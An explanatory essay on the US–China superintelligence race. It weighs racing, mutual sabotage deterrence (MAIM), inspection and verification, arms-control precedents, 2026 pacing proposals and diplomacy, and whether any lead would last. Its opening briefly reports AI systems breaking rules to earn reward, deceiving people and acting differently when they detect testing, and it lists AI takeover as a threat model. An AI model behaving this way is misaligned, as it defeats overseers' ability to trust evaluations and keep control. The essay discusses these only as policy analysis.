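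Some evidence supports this worry. Rendall and colleagues cite incident reports from the summer of 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when doing so earns a reward. Researchers have also caught AI systems deceiving people. The most capable models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so a good test result may be a poor guide to how a model will act in use. These failures show that developers cannot yet be sure what they have trained, although all these systems fall far short of superintelligence and cheating on a task is not the same as trying to seize power. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

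Supporters of racing have a serious reply. Safety researchers may need more capable AI, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing AI down would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that there may be something in this, but say that much of the necessary work is political. Faster AI would not by itself get a treaty through a legislature, keep the technology from would-be tyrants, or persuade the loser of a race not to start a war. They list five kinds of catastrophe, by which they mean something comparable to at least 100 million deaths:

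1. AI with the wrong goals takes over.
2. A person or group uses obedient AI to dominate everyone else.
3. States fight a preventive war.
4. A series of smaller disruptions causes society to collapse.
5. People gradually hand so much over to AI that they can no longer take it back.

Making AI do what its makers intend would remove only the danger of AI with the wrong goals. If the five dangers were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of happening (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent.

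In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes using part of a comfortable lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume both that China would let the United States build such a lead without going to war and that the American government would want to use it for safety. They say the current administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals. Even under leaders who cared more about safety, a two-year lead would leave plenty of time for testing but give a frightened rival the most reason to attack. A two-month lead might provoke the rival less, because the rival could still hope to win, but it would leave almost no time for testing.

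### Liberty at home

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing for the sake of democracy, because an American victory could also end democracy in America. The AI would answer to a small group, perhaps a company, the head of the project or part of the security services. If it gave that group an advantage over every foreign army, it would also give them an advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the country, which would make a coup much easier. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and Katzke and Futerman want an AI that would likewise put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. Nobody knows how to build one, and working out which principles it should follow would take long public debate, which conflicts with the speed and secrecy that a race calls for.

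Pressure on normal government could begin well before superintelligence existed. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would favour whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required "short-circuiting" the government's traditional processes. People may talk more boldly in an exercise than they would act in office, but these participants were responding to a belief about the race that real officials could also hold.

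Even with the danger at home, the two possible victories would differ. A Chinese victory would give superintelligence to a government that is already authoritarian, whereas an American victory would give it to one whose elections and courts might survive. Katzke and Futerman say they would prefer American dominance to Chinese or Russian if the United States kept its democratic character, but they doubt that it would. Congress could divide control of the project among several bodies or give judges access to it, but these safeguards would have to be in place before the AI was, and each would take time.

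### What the odds would have to be

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is the sensible choice for a government that puts its own state's survival first. The United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and either lose control or gain a decisive advantage. The government regards these outcomes as equally bad, so it takes the 10 per cent risk.

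Small changes to these figures would reverse the answer. If finishing the project also carried more than about an 11 per cent chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk of racing would rise above the 20 per cent risk of holding back. Even without any risk of war, holding back would be safer if American restraint made China less likely to build superintelligence and so reduced that 20 per cent to below 10.

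Whether restraint would have that effect is probably the most important disagreement. Supporters of racing say that a state which stops alone simply hands the prize to its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race whatever happened. They deny that any government could be so certain, and they think that racing makes a rival much more likely to race. (In the language of game theory, Katzke and Futerman see a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.)

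The two sides also disagree about how bad the outcomes are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when the Manhattan Project considered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, saying it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If China were sure to keep control of its AI, a government that thought extinction more than twice as bad as Chinese domination would hold back at 10 and 20 per cent.

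Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, and a government that already fears its rival is likely to overestimate the rival's chances and underestimate its own chance of an accident. The argument against racing is most persuasive for a state deciding whether to start a race. It is weaker for a state whose rival is already well ahead and shows no sign of stopping, because holding back may no longer prevent a war or an accident.

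## The case that rivals can restrain one another

A government that could count on its rivals to hold back would have much less reason to hurry. States might restrain one another through threats, with each warning that it will wreck the other's project if the work comes too close to superintelligence, or through an agreement that lets each side check on the other. In practice the two overlap, because a government has to see what its rival is doing for its threats to be much use, and an agreement is little use if nobody will enforce it.

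### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They call this condition *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence. If it keeps control of the AI, it can dominate China, and if it loses control, the AI may destroy both countries. China does badly either way, so it would rather stop the project than wait. The United States would reason the same way about a Chinese project.

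The threat is supposed to work as follows:

1. A state's intelligence services discover that a rival is close to superintelligence, or is about to set off an intelligence explosion.
2. The state warns the rival to stop or to let inspectors in.
3. If the rival carries on, the state moves up an *escalation ladder*. It begins with covert sabotage, goes on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.
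4. The rival's leaders, who can see all this coming, decide not to make the attempt.

Under MAIM, rivals would attack a state for building superhuman AI, whereas a nuclear state can keep thousands of warheads and face retaliation only if it fires one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, therefore compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also set a lower standard for MAIM than people set for nuclear deterrence, because it would have to hold only for some years, until states could replace it with verifiable limits.

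Hendrycks and Khoja think that AI projects are easy to disrupt at present. The most advanced ones need hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid protecting their projects in ways that would alarm rivals, and to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack. The original MAIM proposal also recommends building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

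In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy at the think tank IAPS, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. There is a clear red line, everyone can see an attack coming, and everyone knows who launched it. The victim's weapons survive, its retaliation gets through, the weapons do not escape human control, and both sides understand all of this. They judge that MAIM lacks four of these (the clear red line, visible attacks, known attackers and shared understanding) and may lack the other three.

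Hendrycks and Khoja reply that two of the items don't matter, because MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation, and a breakdown stops a project whoever caused it. This is partly right, but it fits poorly with the escalation ladder, which is supposed to show the rival how seriously a state takes the matter. If the rival cannot tell who caused a breakdown, or takes it for an ordinary fault, it learns nothing about anyone's resolve.

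### Knowing when to act

Each side would have to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two possible mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was racing to build superintelligence and order sabotage, when China was preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new design for AI models and do nothing until it was too late.

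Foreign observers can most easily monitor chips, data centres and computing power. Arnold thinks that better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than the leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

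More spying would help, but a government that catches a foreign agent in one of its laboratories cannot easily tell whether the agent came to check on the work or to steal it. A government that is ahead also has good reason to spread false reports that it is behind.

Even if its spies can track a rival's progress, a government still has to decide how much progress is too much. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI with no people involved. They say that, by most projections, this process would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it.

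David Abecassis objects in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is roughly the last point at which anyone could react. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development.) The same AIs that write permitted software could soon be working on a weapon. A developer could also approach the line in small steps, automating slightly more of its research each month, so that no single step seemed worth a war. AI has already sped up Anthropic's research, and nobody has identified a day on which the company crossed a line.

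Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably make more incursions if it knew that NATO countries would never shoot.

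These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but in both the offence is easy to see, because the power goes off or an aircraft appears on radar. With AI, the government making the threat may not know whether an offence has occurred.

Inspections would help with this, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds the argument circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of chips in data centres, which foreign governments could monitor far more easily. The drawbacks would be serious, because the same chips run ordinary services and the world would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of AI.

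### Whether sabotage would stop anyone

An attack on an AI project would probably delay it rather than end it. Developers who notice a problem can restore an earlier saved version of the model. Abecassis points to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, which probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's AI projects, and both carry on more slowly. He has yet to see a game in which sabotage, or even missile strikes, halted AI development, though he admits that the sample is limited.

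Michael Mazarr of RAND is more doubtful still. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he recalls an essay he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, his colleagues, which argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a small number of enormous and fragile facilities. Both claims can be true, because stopping all of a rival's advanced AI research would require hitting far more targets than interrupting one training run. A single interruption might be enough if the rival were only a few months ahead, but keeping it from ever finishing would require repeated successful sabotage against defences that improved each time.

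Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also noticed a weakness in the incentives that a threat of sabotage creates. A state that gives up its project is certain to lose it, while a state that carries on loses it only if the sabotage works. If an attack has a 70 per cent chance of success, a state that ignores the threat still has a 30 per cent chance of finishing. If the loss of the project is the only penalty, the state may as well try.

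To change that calculation, the rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, such as attacks on other industries or on the armed forces. In deterrence theory, this is *punishment*, which harms a state even if its action succeeds, as opposed to *denial*, which makes the action likely to fail. Abecassis notes that threats of punishment are usually less stable and more likely to escalate.

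Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. That state would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow it down. It might also choose safer research methods if rivals made clear that they regarded an intelligence recursion as the most provocative one. If it refused to talk, others would at least know what it intended. These benefits would slow the race and give better warning, but that is much less than deterring states from racing at all.

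China might also not dare to attack American data centres. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a Chinese leader would have to consider that risk. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this vague American threat as proof that ambiguity works, but it would also deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends. Delaney thinks China could demonstrate its resolve by escalating gradually, although American officials, who have heard many "final warnings" from Beijing, might still think it was bluffing.

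Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr observe that a state which reached superintelligence before it was attacked could then prevent the attack, so the threat gives it a reason to hide its work and hurry. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a bleaker version of this argument, in which each side launches an unfinished and unsafe system to get in first because the prize is worth the whole world.

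Delaney has estimated the odds of MAIM. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The combined chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These estimates are one analyst's guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. It would be 51 per cent if each estimate were 80 per cent, and under 13 per cent if each were 50 per cent.

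Countries outside the main rivalry could upset even a stable balance. Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has no other way to compete. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

### Protection instead of threats

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so a rival would never face a single moment when it had to strike or submit. Each country would spread out and protect its AI systems, watch the other closely, and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium". He models it on the Cold War, in which he thinks the two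 sides avoided war because both had weapons that could survive a first strike, rather than because they constantly threatened to launch one. Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy relies on the same kind of resilience.

A government cannot fully follow both Mazarr and Hendrycks, because MAIM requires data centres that a rival could damage, which Resilient Equilibrium rules out. In Perry World House's collection of papers, Karl Mueller makes the general point that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

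Which of them is right depends mostly on how fast AI improves. If an intelligence explosion takes a few months, protecting data centres also protects the project that rivals fear, and a promise not to attack it would be hard to keep. If progress is gradual, MAIM creates a risk of war over something that rivals could have matched. Governments would have to choose before they knew which was true, because burying a data centre takes time. Mazarr observes that neither Washington nor Beijing yet behaves as though a decisive moment were near.

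### What inspectors could check

Delaney thinks that MAIM could last for years only if each side could verify what the other was doing. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that deterrence should lead to verification. So even a strategy that begins with threats would eventually need inspectors, who would find some things much easier to check than others.

| Subject of the inspection | What inspectors could establish | What they could miss |
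|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many leave each factory, and where large shipments go | Smuggled chips, or a stockpile from before the agreement |
| Data centres | Their location, size and growth | What the machines inside are computing |
| Power use | Whether a site draws more power than its declared machines need | Small sites that look like any other large building |
| Algorithms | Little, unless the owner shows them the code | A method that does the same work with fewer chips |
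| Small research teams | Sometimes, who works where | Ideas, which need no special equipment |

A large hidden data centre would be easier to find than a small one. If one advanced chip, with its share of the cooling, uses 1.5 kilowatts, a data centre with 100,000 chips would need 150 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 125,000 American homes. Inspectors with satellite pictures and power grid records would have a good chance of finding it. A data centre with 1,000 chips would need 1.5 megawatts, about as much as a hospital.

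An agreement based on counting chips would also weaken as algorithms improved. Suppose a treaty limits each project to 100,000 chips, and better algorithms halve the number needed for a given result every year (an invented rate). After three years, 12,500 chips could do what 100,000 did at the start, while drawing less than 19 megawatts. The negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit and agree on each reduction by estimating the progress of research that neither side wanted to reveal.

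Hendrycks and Khoja mention two tools that might help. One would verify where chips are, so that a state could not secretly move a shipment from a declared site to an undeclared one. The other would use AI to help inspect data centres. In principle, an AI could examine the code on a foreign machine and report only whether it broke the rules, so the owner would not have to reveal its secrets to a rival's engineers. Arnold objects that these AI inspectors do not exist yet and may arrive only after AI has advanced past the point where they were needed. Even a perfect inspection of a finished model would not be enough because, as Abecassis notes, developers can make a model considerably more capable after its training ends.

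Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Perry World House's collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and distinctive facilities, whereas civilian and military AI often do the same things on the same machines. Inspectors who saw enough to verify the military uses would also see many military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would require military AI to be recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by running on distinct hardware or carrying a watermark that others could verify. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, because members could charge governments more and outsiders might lose access to valuable markets.

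A cartel of this kind could help with drones and targeting software, but it would help less with superintelligence, which a company might train for entirely civilian purposes and a government might then put to military use.

### The record of arms control

Past agreements give little reason to hope that a treaty could hold back a technology that governments badly want. Tomasik quotes Ted Greenwood, who studied nuclear arms control in the 1980s. Greenwood found no case in which an agreement had stopped a technical advance that the United States both wanted when it signed and could have made while the agreement lasted. He thought one agreement, SALT II, might have held back the Soviet Union. It limited the number of separately aimed warheads on existing missiles. In 1990 he added that the INF Treaty, under which the two countries scrapped their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, was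 arguably more significant. But that treaty removed one use of a known technology and did not stop anyone from developing a new one.

Tomasik cites the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as successes. States agreed to the laser ban in 1995, before the weapons were standard equipment in any army, so it is at least possible for states to give up a weapon early.

The bans fit Greenwood's finding better than they seem to, because states have found it easiest to ban weapons they could do without, and none of the banned weapons was very attractive to a strong state. In Perry World House's collection, James Fearon attributes the limited use of chemical and biological weapons partly to fear of retaliation and partly to practical difficulties, such as keeping a disease from infecting the attacker's own population.

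Much depends on whether governments want superintelligence. A government that expects to control it will want it very much, and Greenwood's record suggests that a treaty would not restrain that government. A government that expects to lose control of it would be more like a general whose biological weapon might infect his own troops. On this view, evidence that AI is hard to control would help an agreement more than skillful drafting would. Greenwood's evidence also covers only one pair of states and mostly one kind of weapon, and neither state believed that its next missile might escape its control and kill everyone.

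The legal scholar John McGinnis argued in 2010 that verifying a ban on AI weapons was "beyond the capability of international institutions". He wrote before the most advanced AI needed data centres that are visible from space. Inspectors today would have more to look at than he could have expected, at least while superintelligence seems to require computing on that scale.

### Signing and cheating

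The ban on biological weapons is also the best example of the secret cheating that sceptics fear. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built up a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no system of inspections, and the Russian government did not admit to the programme until 1992. This supports the position of Hendrycks and colleagues, who reject treaties that nobody can verify.

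A secret AI project could be worse than a secret stock of anthrax because, as Shulman and Armstrong warned, the cheating state might become too strong to punish. Delaney adds that without good verification, each side would feel pressure to cheat first.

Inspectors would need to catch only the serious violations, but they would have to do so before it was too late. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret project. If the project needs a year, they have about a 72 per cent chance of discovering it in time. If it needs only three months, the chance falls to 27 per cent. An agreement would therefore be much safer if it kept everyone a long way from superintelligence than if it let them stop just short of it. This is another argument for the early red lines that Abecassis prefers, at chip factories and large data centres.

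Somebody would then have to act on what the inspectors found. In 2023 MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". This combines the two routes by using the threat of force to back an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly expect wary rivals to reject a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations. This partly answers the sceptics' objection that punishment comes too late once a cheat has won, because a state can interrupt a project that is still a year from finishing.

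### Pacing and talks in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

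In a November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei proposed laws that would require frontier companies to assess the risks of their models and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

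Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be shaping the rules to suit themselves. He may be right, but that doesn't affect whether the waiting periods would make AI safer.

A more serious difficulty for a plan meant to survive international rivalry is that American laws would not bind Chinese laboratories. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. If American companies made no progress during each waiting period and China did not pause too, two waits of 90 days or three of 60 would use up that lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because a company could keep working with its older models while it waited. Still, a government that believed it was in a race would weigh the delay carefully, and would be much readier to accept it if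 its rival also waited.

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". This name could mislead because Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese government's statement calls them the "AI Dialogue".

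An incident channel could give officials an alternative to acting on a guess. In Arnold's example of the misunderstood chip stockpile, American officials could call Beijing and ask what the chips were for, though they might not believe the answer.

Trump and Xi met again at a summit in Shenzhen in November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

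*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because a weapon that requires a human order may need only a software change to act without one. The understanding covers only the use of AI in war, so both countries could honor it fully and still race to develop superintelligence.

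### A joint project

Rivals could also build advanced AI together, an idea often called a "CERN for AI" after the multinational physics laboratory near Geneva. Hendrycks and colleagues mention it briefly. Member governments would contribute chips, money and researchers to a shared laboratory and share the results. No member would have to fear that another would finish first, and each would have its own people inside, who would understand the work far better than visiting inspectors could.

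Mueller lists joint development by American and Chinese firms as one way the two countries might reassure each other. He suggests that even a multinational project without China could reassure Beijing, if Chinese leaders thought America's allies would act as a restraint. That is possible, but they could just as easily see the project as an alliance against them. Mueller warns that sharing technology tends to make a rival more capable as well as less suspicious.

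Members of the shared laboratory could still cheat. A researcher could learn a method there and take it home to a secret national project, so the members would need to ban such projects and look for them. They would also have to decide who could give the AI orders, because they could not all use a superintelligence to get their own way in a dispute over Taiwan. CERN avoids this problem since its members can all use the same discovery about a particle without any of them losing by it.

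Delaney describes the hope behind MAIM as a looser arrangement, in which the United States and China would keep separate projects and make them more capable slowly and at about the same rate, each knowing that the other would sabotage a sudden attempt to pull ahead. They would not need to share control of anything, but each would have to satisfy itself that the other had no hidden project.

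## The case that no state's lead would last

Many specialists in military affairs expect that the first state to build superhuman AI would gain only a brief advantage, in which case its rivals would need neither threats nor treaties. They doubt that a state could keep the technology to itself for long, or quickly use it to build armed forces that nobody could resist. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, but still concludes that building it would not automatically make the United States or China dominant. Either would still have to find tasks that AGI did more cheaply than the alternatives and turn the results into wealth or weapons, which might sometimes be unworkable.

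Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under President Biden, takes a similar view in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. He says a government would have to make several assumptions to think that coming second would be fatal, and he doubts them all. It would have to believe that AGI will arrive all at once and be almost certain that it could not catch up quickly. It would probably also have to be almost certain that the winner's AGI would cancel its nuclear deterrent.

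### Leaks and copies

The atomic bomb is the usual precedent. The United States first tested one in 1945, and despite intense American secrecy, the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960, and China, then a very poor country, in 1964.

These dates show that a determined state can follow a leader into a difficult technology, but not that most states can. Only nine have nuclear weapons today, and a first test falls far short of an arsenal that could survive an attack. Catching up may also be harder with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. A few dozen dependable warheads can deter a state with thousands, so a follower only had to reach a fixed standard. A state that builds the AI its rival had last year may still fall short if the rival's AI has improved since then.

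AI secrets will probably leak faster than nuclear secrets did. Paul Scharre of CNAS, a former soldier who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that algorithms are very hard to keep secret. Spies once had to carry paper out of a vault, but a hacker who gets into the right system can take everything in it, as Chinese hackers did with millions of US government personnel records. AI companies also reveal a lot by publishing their research.

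A follower can also learn from the finished product. In *distillation*, developers train a new model on a stronger model's answers, so they may need no more access than a customer has. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, notes that the Soviet hydrogen bomb came three years after the American one, but puts the gap at about three months for a model that a rival can distil. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, US Navy engineering officer Sean Lavelle points to DeepSeek's R1. It used a reasoning technique that OpenAI had only recently pioneered, and it came close to matching OpenAI's best model.

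Rivals may not always be able to catch up through hacking or published research. Horowitz thinks that hackers probably attack every AI company daily, but he warns against believing in magic cyber weapons that can open any network. Scharre concedes that companies may stop publishing as their methods become more valuable, much as drug firms guard their trade secrets.

A stolen model is also of little use without computers to run it. Scharre thinks the United States has no lasting advantage in algorithms but a massive one in computing power. If China stole a superhuman AI and had a tenth as many suitable chips as the United States, it could run only about a tenth as many copies. By the time those copies were working, the American ones might have built the next version.

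### The measured gap

By late 2026, there were rough estimates of China's lag. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. He used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In October, Epoch AI put downloadable models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

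A three-month gap is much shorter than the four-year nuclear monopoly. It suggests that Chinese companies can soon match American companies' commercial models on general tests. But it doesn't show how far apart the two countries' best models are. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and Chinese companies may also be holding some back.

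The cybersecurity figure concerns a skill that armed forces want, and it suggests that the gap in such a skill can be larger than the average gap. But it too describes models that anyone can download, not the tools of Chinese military hackers. Neither figure accounts for how many copies of its models each country could run.

Months are a poor measure of a lead if the pace of progress changes. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, a country three months behind has AI that can handle tasks about 60 per cent as long as the leader's AI can. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same three-month lag would mean its AI could handle tasks only an eighth as long. People who think a small lead could be decisive expect this kind of acceleration, so a short lag today doesn't reassure them.

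### From invention to use

A state that kept its AI secret would still have to put it to use, which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks matters more than inventing it first. Ding told Stanford HAI that he found countries rose by slowly adapting *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, to many industries. The traditional view instead credits the rise of great powers to their lead in a few new industries, such as cotton textiles in the early nineteenth century and chemicals in the late nineteenth. Ding based his *diffusion theory*, as he explained to ECIPE (2025), on the first two industrial revolutions and the later competition between the United States and Japan in information technology.

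*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) extended the theory to armed forces. It defines a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, has many different uses across the economy, and brings its full benefits only when other things change to suit it. For example, factory owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came later, when they removed the central shafts and belts and gave each machine its own motor.

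Armies and navies were just as slow to adopt electricity. The electric dynamo dates from 1871 and the steam turbine generator from 1884. Electricity played a notable part in the First World War, and its military uses were still multiplying in the 1920s and 1930s. Fleets used it for wireless telegraphy, forts for searchlights, and submarines for propulsion, and it made the factories that supplied them more productive. A six-month head start would have mattered very little in a process that took half a century.

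Scharre applies the same reasoning to AI today. He estimates that the US military is at least five and perhaps ten years behind the frontier in adopting AI, so he thinks a gap of six to twelve months between American and Chinese laboratories "means nothing". The delay comes partly from procurement rules and partly from habit. The US Air Force, for example, has its drone pilots wear flight suits and sit in a cockpit on the ground. The Army, which is less attached to having pilots, uses enlisted "operators" and was quicker to accept automatic take-off and landing, although the same company builds both services' drones.

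A state that invents a technology first can still fall behind in using it. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Scharre recalls that Britain led in inventing carrier aviation but fell behind Japan and the United States between the world wars because of bureaucratic and cultural squabbles. Horowitz worries that the United States could repeat the mistake by making the breakthroughs in AI first but putting them to use later than China.

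Yet diffusion theory doesn't quite support the claim that no lead would last. Ding and Dafoe argued against scholars who expected general-purpose technologies to spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces. They found that states that fall behind do not always catch up. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to build on this start. Russia's output of electricity per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Slow diffusion favours a state with a strong civilian industry behind its armed forces, and Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. Under his theory, leads can last for decades, but a few months at the start would not decide who has them, which removes much of the reason to hurry.

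One objection to the comparison with electricity is that an AGI might plan a factory's reorganisation and do much of the work itself. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Perry World House's collection, doubts that a lack of intelligence is what holds organisations back. A brilliant plan for drone swarms would still require thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and know things that they don't share. That seems right in peacetime, but a government that believed it was about to lose its independence might override such disagreements. Scharre notes that armed forces already at war, as in Ukraine, have much stronger reasons to adopt what works.

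### Factories and test ranges

A superintelligence might design a missile in an afternoon, but somebody would have to build it. In the usual cycle, as Lavelle describes it, troops notice a problem, scientists establish what is possible, engineers design and build a prototype, testers try it, and factories produce it in quantity. AI could do the thinking at each stage much faster, but laboratories would still have to make and measure new materials, and only wind tunnels and test ranges could show which designs worked.

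Suppose, for illustration, that a new missile normally takes ten years, with four for design and analysis and six for physical work. If AI makes design and analysis a hundred times faster, they take about two weeks. The missile still takes just over six years, so the whole process is only 1.7 times faster. Calculations in which a six-month lead yields decades of military progress assume that building and testing speed up along with research.

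Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that the enemy would adapt. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. Any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other's main target, so an AI-equipped army would lose equipment quickly and could advance only as fast as its factories replaced it. Better plans would not always win either, because an opponent can avoid being predictable. Even if an AGI found the best available plan, that plan could still fail. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 succeeded through deception, but if the French and British had realised sooner where the main attack was coming, they could have cut the German army off.

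Cheap weapons may even help the weaker side. Scharre (2026) argues that the conflict with Iran showed drones and AI "leveling the playing field" between the United States and its adversaries. But many countries can buy or build today's weapons, so the conflict is weaker evidence about a superintelligence that only one country has.

Aschenbrenner replies that AI would remove the physical limits as well, by designing robots that build more robots. In Situational Awareness, he suggests that such an economy might grow by tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent a year, it would reach nearly fourteen times its original size in a decade, while a rival growing at 3 per cent would be about a third larger. The leader could then win by sheer quantity, with "billions of drones".

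The first robots would still have to come from ordinary factories, so the process would start more slowly than an intelligence explosion in software. That might help China, the world's largest manufacturer, even if American AI were better. Lavelle expects a decisive edge to go to whichever country can turn designs into equipment fastest.

### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

A state with better AI and more factories would still face its rivals' nuclear weapons. Fearon gives the fullest argument that those weapons would continue to deter it. He says the leading state could escape retaliation only with a first strike that destroyed the rival's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defence against the weapons that survived. He considers both unlikely, even with superintelligence.

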